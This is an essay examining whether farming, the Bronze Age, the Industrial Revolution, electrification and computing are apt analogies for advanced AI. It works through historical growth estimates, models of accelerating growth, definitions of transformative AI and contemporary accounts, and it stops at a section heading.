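# Are Past Technological Transitions Good Analogies for Advanced AI?

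## The comparison and the transitions it draws on

A technological transition is a period in which a new technology changes how most people in a society produce, live and govern themselves. The usual examples are the spread of farming, the Bronze Age, the Industrial Revolution in Britain, electrification and computing. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often claim that its arrival resembles one or more of these. Many of them mean advanced AI, which is AI that can do most of the cognitive work people now do for pay, whether or not such AI exists yet. Cognitive work produces judgements, plans, texts, designs or decisions rather than physical force or movement.

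People compare advanced AI with past technological transitions in order to reassure, to deflate expectations, to warn, or to say how big the change will be. Evidence that supports the comparison for one of these purposes often doesn't support it for another.

### Four uses of the comparison

In the reassuring version of the comparison, people feared earlier machines but did well out of them. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, opposes stringent AI regulation partly on the ground that two centuries of great technological advances brought neither widespread job losses nor social instability. ITIF concedes that this record would be much less comforting if AI were unlike any earlier technology, so its case depends on showing that AI resembles earlier technologies. Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025),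 an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, supports the point about jobs by arguing that if each wave of machines had pushed unemployment higher, only a small and shrinking number of people would still have work.

Someone who deflates, by contrast, may accept that AI will have very large effects and deny only that they will come soon. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts is the usual authority for this view. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021), he found that steam, electricity and information technology all had big effects on productivity (output per hour of work), but only after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) similarly say that breakthroughs often come suddenly, while adoption and labour-market change are often gradual.

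The warning is that a transition can harm the people who live through it. Kishtainy retells Friedrich Engels's account of Manchester's hand-loom weavers, who worked 18-hour days for collapsing wages as the power loom took over their trade. In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) expect AI, like metallurgy, steam, electricity and the internet, to offer tremendous gains in well-being but also to threaten to disempower many people. Crafts disputes the history behind the warning and denies that the First Industrial Revolution is a template for a technology that badly harms workers' living standards.

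Other people use the comparison mainly to say how large the change will be. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, open with a remark by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that AI is "more profound than fire or electricity". Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, expects future historians to divide the past into before and after AI, and likens the present to the years when the first factories appeared in the north of England. Such claims leave open whether the change will be good, and for whom.

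In four pages, Kishtainy reassures readers about the span of two centuries, lowers their expectations for the first few decades, and warns about people whose whole working lives fell within those decades. These points are consistent, because new jobs did eventually appear in large numbers, but too late to help a weaver in Manchester.

### The transitions

**Farming.** *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) dates the first impact of plant domestication to 9000–8000 BCE. That date applies to the earliest farmers, in the Near East; people elsewhere took up farming later, some of them independently. Over the following millennia, most of humanity moved from hunting and gathering to living in settled communities, and eventually in large civilisations. This change is usually called the Neolithic or agricultural revolution.

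**Bronze.** Archaeologists usually date the Bronze Age in the Near East to roughly 3300 to 1200 BCE, though dates differ for other regions. Bronze is an alloy of copper and tin, hard enough for good tools and weapons. The two metals seldom occur in the same place, so bronze makers depended on long-distance trade. Writing appeared around the start of the period (Baily and colleagues give 3400–3200 BCE), and iron spread at its end. Discussions of AI tend to include bronze in a broader category, as Lempert and colleagues do when they refer to metallurgy.

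Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place the **Industrial Revolution** in Britain from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century. Steam engines replaced human, animal and natural power in mining, textiles and transport (*Deep learning, deep change?*, 2018), and production moved into factories. Earlier societies had also enjoyed bursts of prosperity, but many economic historians think this one was different because growth became self-sustaining and has continued ever since.

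Kishtainy dates the start of **electrification** to the late 19th century, while Baily and colleagues date its initial impact to the early 20th. Both can be right, because a technology can exist for decades before it matters much to the economy. Electricity lit homes and workplaces cheaply. It also freed factory owners from the belts that had carried power to each machine, so they could lay out their buildings differently.

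**Computing** is a transition of the late 20th century, and much of its effect was on administration and communication. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, divides the last fifty years into personal computing, the internet, mobile networks and now AI. On that reading, AI is the latest stage of a transition already under way.

The boundaries between transitions are partly a matter of convention. The economist Robert Ayres, whose scheme Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce, counts five technological transformations since 1770 and places two of them in the first Industrial Revolution. His count provides more past cases than one that includes only farming and industry, but both provide few.

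### General purpose and revolutionary technologies

Economists have a standard term for technologies like steam and electricity: general purpose technologies. (The initials are GPT, which has nothing to do with the GPT in ChatGPT.) The definition goes back to Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg in 1995. As *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) restates it, a general purpose technology meets three criteria:

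- it is pervasive, with uses across most of the economy;
- it has the potential to keep improving for years;
- it prompts further inventions that build on it or work alongside it.

Baily and colleagues explain why the criteria matter by comparing the light bulb with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. The light bulb made nearly every workplace safer and easier to see in, so productivity grew faster while firms were installing it. Once everyone had light bulbs, the extra growth stopped, though output per hour stayed at its higher level. The dynamo led to electric motors, then to factories with a new layout, then to products and processes that nobody could have made before. Each of these raised growth temporarily, and their effects overlapped, so faster growth lasted much longer. Improvements in the core technology prolong the effect further, because a cheaper and better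 version is worth installing in places where the old one was not.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) states in a single paragraph that AI meets all three criteria. Baily and colleagues examine each criterion separately for generative AI, which produces text, images and code, and find substantial evidence for all three, but they think it is too early to say whether the technology will raise economy-wide productivity growth. Pervasiveness is the difficult criterion to measure, according to *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, because developers can embed AI in almost any other technology.

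Even if AI qualifies as a general-purpose technology, we can infer very little from that about how large a change to expect, because the category is so broad. Baily and colleagues list sixteen examples, adapted from a book by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. They include the domestication of plants, the three-masted sailing ship and lean production, a late 20th-century way of running factories.

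In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2023) argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general purpose technology, and that such technologies typically bring broad economic, military and political change, but in a gradual and staggered way because of various frictions. He also identifies a rarer kind, the revolutionary technology, whose closest historical analogues are the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* similarly distinguishes electric power, as a fundamental enabler of other improvements, from the few changes that reorganised civilisation itself.

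Garfinkel would place AI in the rarer group only if it supplanted human labour in most domains. If it does, he expects a period of unusually profound change. If it helps people with their work, or replaces them in only some domains, electricity and the digital computer remain the better analogies.

People who compare AI with electricity and people who compare it with the Industrial Revolution often disagree about how much human work AI will take over, rather than about history, and the past cannot settle that question. Neither farming nor steam met Garfinkel's condition of replacing human labour in most domains. The condition is therefore a reason to expect AI to bring about a change of similar size, but in a different way.

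### What "transformative AI" means

The best-known definition based on this comparison comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI, roughly, as AI that causes a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Karnofsky was looking for the most extreme scenarios a funder should take seriously, so he started with the most significant developments in history.

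He admitted that this left a great deal to judgement, and added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. The first is to do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives a transition of that size. The second is to perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. The third is for an AI application, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to become the main driver of such a transition. Only the second resembles Garfinkel's condition. An AI that excelled only at research could be transformative in Karnofsky's sense while most people kept their jobs.

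Karnofsky also argued that it would be a mistake to dismiss another such transition as unprecedented or impossible, since two have occurred in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. These precedents do not show that AI will be the next one, and Karnofsky did not claim that they do. He based his estimate of at least a 10% chance within twenty years on other evidence, such as surveys of researchers and recent progress in the field.

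People have understood and defined "transformative AI" in different ways. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected rival definitions, one of which requires only "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and noted that consultancies and the White House were already saying that AI was transforming business and American life. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) credits Karnofsky with a definition under which the transition happens "over a much shorter time period" than earlier transitions. His 2016 definition has no such requirement, so it would also cover a change as large as industrialisation and just as slow.

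Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone addressed this problem by distinguishing levels of change. All the levels involve practically irreversible change, which they define as change that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources available to it. Electricity is a good example, because a society that tried to give it up now would very likely suffer catastrophic loss of life. The levels differ in how much of life the change affects and how extreme it is. Their terms do not correspond to Karnofsky's.

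| What changes | Past example | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's term | Karnofsky's "transformative"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons | Narrowly transformative | No |
| Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Transformative | No |
| The basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Radically transformative | Yes |

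So two people can agree that AI will be "transformative" when one means a change on the scale of electricity and the other means one on the scale of the end of hunting and gathering. Karnofsky's stricter sense is more useful for comparing AI with the transitions to farming and industry.

The examples at the top level, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, are periods of history, whereas those lower down are technologies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology has produced change on that scale by itself, though plant domestication and steam power seem to have started the two revolutions. Clusters of technologies produced the change, perhaps together with other social factors. They plausibly reply that AI may be more like a cluster than a single invention, since the same underlying methods yield language processing, computer vision and robotics. But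 they leave open why steam led to so much more change than electricity did, and without an answer it is hard to say which of the two AI should resemble.

### How an analogy works, and where it breaks

An argument by analogy has four parts: a known case, a new case, features the two share, and a conclusion carried over from the known case to the new one. In the deflating argument, the known case might be electrification, and the new case is AI. The shared features are that both have uses across the economy and that firms must reorganise to benefit. The conclusion is that the benefit of AI will take decades.

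The conclusion carries over to AI only if the features the cases share are what produced the earlier outcome. For electrification that looks right, since rebuilding production lines was slow. It may be less true of AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that AI could match electricity's effect in a much shorter time, because it builds on information technology that firms already have. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) identifies another difference: the agricultural and industrial revolutions began in particular sectors and regions, while AI is spreading through virtually all industries and across the globe from the outset. Both points weaken the inference about delay but don't refute it, because a tool can be available everywhere long before firms have reorganised around it. Neither point bears on whether workers will lose out, which is a separate inference based on different shared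 features.

Makrehchi's paper compares AI with nuclear technology for its catastrophic and irreversible risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work and productivity, and with earlier computing for its falling costs and its concentration among a few producers. Each comparison covers something the others miss. The nuclear comparison holds only in part, because it may apply to the danger but not to the remedy. Nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases them, and Makrehchi concludes that treaties of the kind that worked for arms control may be too slow.

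Sometimes the conclusion drawn from an analogy was not true of the past transition. In the talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) examined a popular argument that AI may matter as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, so working on it must be a good way to influence the future. He was willing to grant that AI may matter that much, but asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wanted to make industrialisation go well, in a way that would have a lasting and foreseeable effect on the world today. It is not clear that this man could have done much. Despite its size, the Industrial Revolution may have given the individuals who lived through it very little influence over how it turned out. If so, even if AI matters as much, that is no reason to expect individuals to be able to influence its course.

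Garfinkel was fairly optimistic about work on AI for other reasons, but he objected to inferring its value merely from a resemblance in size between AI and past transitions. The same objection applies to inferring the speed of AI from its size, or the fate of today's workers from the eventual prosperity of their great-grandchildren. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, from history and from what AI is doing now.

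## How large and how fast the earlier transitions were

Anyone who claims AI will matter as much as farming or steam needs some idea of how much those mattered. There are no national accounts for the distant past, so every figure for it rests on guesswork. The guesses are still useful because some differences between periods are so large that even big errors would not remove them.

### DeLong's index of technology

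The economic historian J. Bradford DeLong (2024), in *Social Theory for the Mid-21st Century*, tried to express what humanity as a whole knows how to do as a single number. He multiplied world income per head by the square root of world population and scaled the result so that 1870 equals 1.

Multiplying income per head by the square root of population is a compromise between ignoring population and counting it in full. If technology were measured by income per head alone, keeping 8 billion people at today's standard of living would take no better technology than keeping 400 million there, which can't be right when land and other resources are scarce. Multiplying by the whole population would credit all the extra output of a larger population to better technology, though some of it comes just from having more workers.

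DeLong puts the index at 0.07 in 3000 BCE, 0.4 in 1500, 1 in 1870 and 23 today. The yearly growth rates follow from these levels (ln is the natural logarithm, which converts a total increase into a steady rate):

- From 3000 BCE to 1500 CE the index rose by a factor of 0.4 / 0.07 ≈ 5.7 in 4,500 years. ln(5.7) / 4,500 ≈ 0.0004, or about 0.04% a year.
- From 1870 to 2024 it rose by a factor of 23 in 154 years. ln(23) / 154 ≈ 0.02, or about 2% a year.

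Over an adult life of 40 years, technology grows by about 1.6% in total at a rate of 0.04% a year (1.0004^40 ≈ 1.016), and by a factor of about 2.2 at 2% a year (1.02^40 ≈ 2.2). So an average adult before 1500 saw almost no change in what humanity could do, while an average adult since 1870 has seen it more than double. These are world averages over very long periods, and a particular town could acquire bronze tools or lose its supply of tin within a few years.

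DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, gives growth rates for shorter periods. The last column here compounds them over 40 years.

| Period | Growth of the index per year | Change in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8000–3000 BCE (early farming) | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| 3000–1000 BCE (Bronze Age) | 0.030% | 1.2% |
| 1000 BCE–150 CE | 0.060% | 2.4% |
| 150–800 | 0.007% | 0.3% |
| 800–1500 | 0.056% | 2.3% |
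| 1500–1770 | 0.17% | 7% |
| 1770–1870 (Industrial Revolution) | 0.33% | 14% |
| Since 1870 | at least 2.1% | at least 130% |

The spread of farming barely shows up in these figures, even though it changed how most of humanity lived. Growth in the classic century of the Industrial Revolution is modest, at 14% per working life. It becomes much faster after 1870, which DeLong calls the real hinge of history. People who compare AI with the Industrial Revolution often have in mind everything that has happened since 1770, which includes this later, faster period.

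### Is 2055 as far from 1905 as 1905 was from the Bronze Age?

DeLong claims that technology will have changed as much between 1905 and 2055 as it did between 3000 BCE and 1905. We can check this against an older table of DeLong's guesses. It lists 15 million people living on $900 a year each in 3000 BCE, 1.3 billion on $1,300 in 1870, 2.1 billion on $3,000 in 1930, 7.8 billion on $12,000 in 2020, and a projected 9.3 billion on about $33,000 in 2077. If we assume steady growth between those dates, we can estimate the figures for 1905 and 2055, then test the claim using different powers of population in the index.

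| Power of population | Increase, 3000 BCE to 1905 | Increase, 1905 to 2055 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (income per head alone) | 2.4-fold | 11-fold |
| ½ (DeLong's choice) | 25-fold | 24-fold |
| 1 (total world income) | 270-fold | 54-fold |

With the square root, the claim is almost exactly right. With income per head alone, it greatly understates the recent change. With total income, it is badly wrong, because the change in the earlier period is then five times as large. DeLong says he would not "die on the hill" of the square root, and he invites better ideas. A safer claim would be that the change in these 150 years is comparable to the change in the previous 5,000. Even that assumes the index will roughly double again by 2055.

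The income figures are also weak. DeLong's older table uses $900 for every date from 6000 BCE to 1000 CE, because he assumes that better technology increased the population while incomes stayed near subsistence. Nearly all of the rise in his index between 3000 BCE and 1500 therefore comes from population, which grew 32-fold in his figures. If the true income in 3000 BCE was $1,200 rather than $900, the 25-fold increase to 1905 falls to 19-fold. The range of plausible incomes is wider than that. For 5000 BCE, DeLong (1998) gave $103 or $381 in 1990 dollars, depending on whether he made an extra allowance for the value of new kinds of goods.

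That allowance is large because it is hard to say what a new good is worth. DeLong's example is *Macbeth*. In 1606 King James could watch it at home for thousands of dollars in today's money, with a month's notice. Anyone can now stream it for a few dollars or less. DeLong reckons that the real price has fallen 40,000-fold, while by standard calculations we are only about 13 times richer than people before 1500. But a seat at a live performance costs perhaps $100, so the price has hardly fallen for someone who wants live actors. In *Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, DeLong (2026) describes his numbers as guesses that are shaky in both concept and evidence.

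Despite all this, the gap between 0.04% and 2% remains large. Even if DeLong has overstated the increase since 1870 by a factor of four, growth since then would still be about 1.1% a year, nearly thirty times the earlier rate. DeLong concludes that history before the steam engine has no useful analogies for what to do when technology destroys whole occupations within a generation. Bronze Age societies did have to remake their institutions as technology changed, but they had many lifetimes to do it. He still thinks we can learn other things from ancient history, such as how élites govern themselves. If he is right, there are only about 250 years of cases for studying how societies cope with fast change.

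### Growth in steps

DeLong's historical figures don't provide a rule for predicting future growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson used an earlier DeLong series to look for such a rule. He modelled total world output over two million years as a short sequence of growth modes. In each mode, the economy doubles at a fixed interval until a much faster mode takes over.

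The new mode starts small inside the old economy. Hanson combined their outputs with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a sets how abrupt the transition is. When a is 1, total output is the sum of the two. When a is large, total output is close to that of the larger mode, so the switch is sharp. When a is close to zero, growth speeds up very gradually. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. Hanson suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry complemented each other.

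He fitted two versions, and prefers the one with three modes:

| Growth mode | Doubling time, three modes | Doubling time, four modes |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed mode, from about 1730 | – | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

In the three-mode version, each new mode shortened the doubling time by a factor of roughly 150 to 240. Hanson gets one of these factors by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as the mode before hunting, which is questionable because brain size isn't economic output. If the next mode shortened the 6.3-year doubling time by the same factors, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The four-mode version gives a doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Hanson's methods for dating the next transition gave years from 1963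 to 2162, some of which had already passed when he wrote.

Hanson's argument for another growth mode is conditional on faster modes being possible and on the next jump resembling earlier ones. In the abstract of the December 2000 version of his paper, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a jump within a century. He also tested the models on data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, and the three-mode version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

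Hanson's preferred version fits the later record less well. Its latest growth mode doubles output every 6.3 years, which means growth of nearly 12% a year, and becomes the larger part of the world economy in 2020. World output actually took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Hanson is therefore extrapolating the next mode from a growth rate that the world has never reached. Even if that rate were right, the extrapolation would be fragile because it rests on only two or three past jumps.

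### Continuous acceleration

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for Karnofsky's organisation Open Philanthropy, treats the same history as one long acceleration. In his model the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × (world output)^B

If B is zero, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Roodman added random shocks to allow for plagues and the fall of empires, and fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019.

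He explains the acceleration with the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. The next generation can therefore invest four times as much, which triples each input from two units to six and raises output ninefold to 36. The standard textbook model of growth avoids this runaway growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the society is.

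With B above zero, output reaches infinity on a definite date. Roodman's median estimate is 2047, give or take 16 years. He regards infinite output as impossible, and takes the result as a sign that growth of this kind is unstable and might end in an explosion or a collapse. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, not entirely seriously, used a similar curve to predict an infinite human population on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

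Roodman also compared each data point with the model's predictions from earlier data alone. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. So the 19th century looks like a break with the past even to someone who expects constant acceleration. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) found it almost exactly on trend on a cruder plot of growth against size, but AI Impacts says it had not investigated the question. Since 1990, growth has been slower than Roodman's model predicts for four data points in a row.

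### Can the data tell the two apart?

Economic growth probably did not accelerate continuously through history. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence for the classic version of continuous acceleration, in which the growth rate rises in direct proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1). As far as he could tell, the population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE in a well-known paper by the economist Michael Kremer come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off change fits the data at least as well as a long acceleration.

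The other datasets don't offer much independent support either. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) shows that the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose series is the main alternative to DeLong's, relied on the same 1978 atlas of population history that Kremer used. If the atlas is wrong, several series that appear to be separate share its errors.

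The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are mostly noise. An error of 1.5 times in the population of the year 1 would change the result. But he thought this was no reason to prefer steps. A model with three separate growth rates has more adjustable parameters, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it, and growth did keep accelerating in the centuries since 1500, where the data are decent. Roodman also replied to Garfinkel, arguing that it matters whether B is above zero, not whether it is exactly 1. His own estimate is about 0.55. (At that value, an economy that doubles in size grows about 46% faster.) But he conceded that the accelerations may have come in episodes, that the episodes may all be behind us, and that with data this bad it's not obvious that sophisticated mathematics beats informal argument.

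I think Garfinkel's doubts weaken the forecasts more than the historical account. If growth has always accelerated with size, we should expect it to accelerate further unless something stops it, and AI is a natural candidate for the cause. If growth has moved in steps, another step is possible, but we can't use the past to predict when. If there was only one exceptional change, around 1800, we have no pattern to extend.

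### Six measures of welfare and power

DeLong, Hanson and Roodman all measured how much people could produce. Muehlhauser instead studied how well people lived and how much power they had. He looked for measures with tolerable worldwide estimates going back thousands of years, and chose six: life expectancy at birth, income per head, the share of people in extreme poverty, the energy each person uses in a day, the capacity to make war, and the share of people who live in a democracy.

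On Muehlhauser's chart, his measures change little for millennia and then turn sharply between about 1800 and 1870. The turn also appears on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant rate would be a straight line. The effects of bronze, writing and the Roman Empire are barely visible. This is compatible with DeLong's index, because Muehlhauser's measures are mostly averages per person, and for most of history people used better technology to support a larger population.

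Muehlhauser calls the picture speculative. He had no long-run data on happiness or slavery. His rough guess is that the share of people in slavery rose until about 500 CE, then soared during the international slave trade before falling steeply. If the chart had included slavery as a seventh line, that line might have looked quite different from the other six until around 1900.

### A slow revolution in Britain

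Most economic historians of Britain think the Industrial Revolution was gradual, though it looks sudden over a long enough timescale. In *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*, Crafts and Harley (1992) restated the case for this view, which rests on revised estimates of national output. The usual measure is total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined.

| Period | Older estimate (Charles Feinstein) | Crafts and Harley |
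|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.2% a year | 0.1% a year |
| 1800–1830 | 1.3% a year | 0.35% a year |

Over the 30 years to 1830, the older rate compounds to a gain of 47% and the newer one to 11%. The newer rates are low because rapid progress was concentrated in a few industries, such as cotton and iron. An industry that makes up 5% of the economy and grows by 10% a year adds only half a percentage point to national growth. Productivity growth reached 0.6–0.8% a year between 1830 and 1860, when steam began to matter to the economy as a whole. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) confirms a gradual acceleration rather than a "take-off".

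British income per head grew by about 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, a rate at which it doubles in about 145 years. Total output grew faster because population was also rising fast. Trend output growth peaked at well over 2% a year in the 19th century, compared with well below 1% in the three centuries before. The word "revolution" fairly describes the result and the fact that growth never stopped, but it is misleading about the pace.

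### What AI would have to do to growth

AI could be extremely valuable without belonging in this series of transitions. If it raised world growth from 3% to 4% a year, people would be nearly 50% richer after 40 years than they would otherwise have been. But the world economy grew even faster than that in the 1950s and 1960s.

DeLong's rate of technological growth rose about sixfold in 1870, from 0.33% to 2.1% a year. To repeat that jump, AI would have to raise the rate to about 13% a year, so that technology doubled every five or six years. Tom Davidson sets the threshold for "explosive" growth at 30% a year in world output, which means a doubling in under three years. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* summarises his work. Hanson's next growth mode would be even faster than Davidson's threshold.

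Nothing like this appears in the statistics. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year, and growth has since been nearer 3%. American output per hour has grown by roughly 2 to 3% a year in the mid-2020s, faster than in the 2010s but well within the post-war range.

These totals might not show a transition in its early stages. Hanson argues that a new mode grows fast inside the old economy long before it is big enough to affect the total. He cites science, where the number of journals was already doubling about every 15 years from 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He adds that most fast-growing activities never transform the economy, and slow down as its size begins to limit them. Rapid growth within the AI industry is therefore weak evidence about whether a new transition has begun.

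The British figures show why it would be hard to tell early on whether AI's effect will be as big as the Industrial Revolution's. A statistician using modern methods in 1830, 70 years after the period began, would have found productivity growing by about a third of a percentage point a year. Ordinary growth figures in 2026 are good evidence that no jump on Hanson's scale has started, but they can't rule out a start as slow as Britain's.

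## What people living through the transitions noticed and feared

Some people put AI in perspective by saying that earlier generations went through something just as bewildering. Testing that claim requires evidence of how people experienced past transitions, which growth figures don't provide.

In science fiction and in much writing about AI, a singularity is a point after which technology changes too fast for anyone to foresee what comes next. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argued that the singularity has already happened, that we call it the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He argued that the long nineteenth century had all the features people expect of a singularity, including unpredictable exponential growth, a "profoundly dis-orienting transformation" of human life, and vast inhuman systems for processing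 information (markets and bureaucracies). DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agreed and added that we may never again see so profound a change happen so quickly. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell instead treats AI as the latest step in a "Slow Singularity" that began over two centuries ago and is still going on.

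Makrehchi takes the opposite view, that no past transition was a singularity in the strict sense, because people eventually found norms and institutions to govern each one. But both sides describe whole societies over many decades, and no one lived through the entire period from 1776 to 1918.

### Hindsight, lifetimes and local shocks

Work, travel and government in England changed enormously between 1776 and 1914, but this took the length of two long lives, so the full change is visible only in hindsight. The change within one working life was much smaller. DeLong's index rose about 14% over a working life during the classic Industrial Revolution, though it has more than doubled over a working life since 1870. Even when the averages barely move, someone can lose a trade, a village or a country in a single year.

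These local shocks happen even when average growth is steady. DeLong estimates in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air* that in each thirty-year period since 1870, about four-fifths of the world economy became roughly 25% more productive, while the other fifth became five times as productive. Together these double the average (0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2), but almost nobody worked in an industry where productivity doubled. Most people saw modest improvement, and a minority saw their work become unrecognisable. The fast-changing fifth is partly different in each generation, so people could see their work transformed even if their parents' work had changed little.

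Shalizi's argument about the total amount of change is convincing. But to support the claim that people found the transition as disorienting as AI may be, we need evidence of local shocks and of how much changed within a single lifetime, so we need to look at what people wrote at the time.

### The Bronze Age

We have almost no evidence of how people experienced the Bronze Age. About 5,000 of the earliest written tablets survive from Mesopotamia and its surroundings, dating from roughly 3350 to 3000 BCE, and most are administrative records of goods such as food rations. Scribes also kept lists of words, and they copied one of these, a list of professions, almost unchanged for more than a thousand years. The list is weak evidence that work itself hardly changed, because scribes learned their craft by copying old lists and may have kept this one out of habit.

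Later texts are more personal. Assyrian merchants who carried tin into Anatolia around 1900 BCE left thousands of letters, largely about prices, debts and family quarrels. The merchants don't seem to have found metal remarkable. But people who could write rarely smelted or ploughed, and educated people in the ancient world often looked down on crafts. DeLong quotes the Roman philosopher Seneca, who credited mechanical inventions to minds that were nimble but not great. So the fact that few people wrote about being amazed by new technology is only weak evidence that nobody was.

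The slow pace of change is better evidence, because most farmers must have died using much the same tools they had grown up with. DeLong points out that before 1800 an economy usually worked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning. It is hard to see what would have bewildered people in general. The Greek poet Hesiod, writing around 700 BCE, knew that people had used bronze before iron, but he told it as a story about successive races of humans, most worse than the last, which suggests he placed the change in the remote past.

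Some Bronze Age lives must still have changed violently. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that weapons, conquest and elite control plausibly dominated many people's early experience of metals, though it grants that metal tools also had immediate benefits. This is an inference, since the victims left no accounts, but ancient DNA gives it some support. The genetic make-up of Britain's population changed massively in the centuries around the arrival of the Beaker Complex, a set of pottery styles and burial customs that came at about the same time as metalworking (Armit and Reich 2021, *The return of the Beaker Folk?*). *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* studies 30 people from twelve burial sites in south-west England and dates the turnover there to somewhere between 3100 and 2550 BCE. The newcomers buried some of their dead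 in tombs that the earlier population had built.

A window of 550 years is too wide to show what anyone experienced. Armit and Reich propose two explanations, which they call Beaker Colonisation and Steppe Drift. A farmer could have watched strangers take over the valley if colonists arrived in large numbers, but perhaps nobody noticed if the new ancestry spread gradually over many generations. The DNA also doesn't show that metal was the newcomers' advantage.

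When Bronze Age writers do describe their world ending, the cause is usually war. Sumerian poets mourning the fall of the city of Ur, around 2000 BCE, described famine and corpses in the streets. They blamed invaders and the gods, not new inventions.

### Britain's economists expected growth to stop

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the same year James Watt's first steam engines went into commercial use. *Energy, Entropy, Constraints, and Creativity in Economic Growth and Crises* points out that Smith was nevertheless describing an agrarian economy, in which wealth came from land, labour and capital. He thought a country could eventually acquire its "full complement of riches" and then stop growing.

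Thomas Malthus warned in 1798 that population would grow exponentially while the food supply grew only by fixed amounts. But output was beginning to grow faster than population, as *Spread of the cycles* explains. In 1817, David Ricardo gave a more detailed reason to expect stagnation. He argued that a growing population needs more food, so farmers have to cultivate worse land. Food becomes more expensive, employers must pay higher money wages so that workers can eat, and profits fall until nobody has much reason to invest.

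*Is there a “Ricardian Vice”?* presents evidence that Ricardo followed developments in farming and manufacturing closely and was beginning to see machine-making as an "engine of growth". In 1821 he added a chapter to his book conceding that machinery could harm workers. Yet in 1848 John Stuart Mill still expected growth to end, and thought this might be no bad thing. *Slouching Towards Utopia* (DeLong, 2022) quotes Mill's doubt that all the machines yet invented had "lightened the day's toil of any human being".

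These were intelligent people with good information, and Mill's book appeared more than seventy years after Watt's first commercial engines. Their mistake is easier to understand given how slowly productivity was growing at the time. Mounk writes in Persuasion that the significance of AI today is as obvious as that of the Industrial Revolution should have been in early 19th-century Manchester. Perhaps it should have been, but Ricardo only glimpsed it. This history partly supports Mounk, because it shows that experts can underestimate a transition they are living through, but it doesn't show that the whole country felt overwhelmed by the change.

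### Carlyle, the railways and a late name

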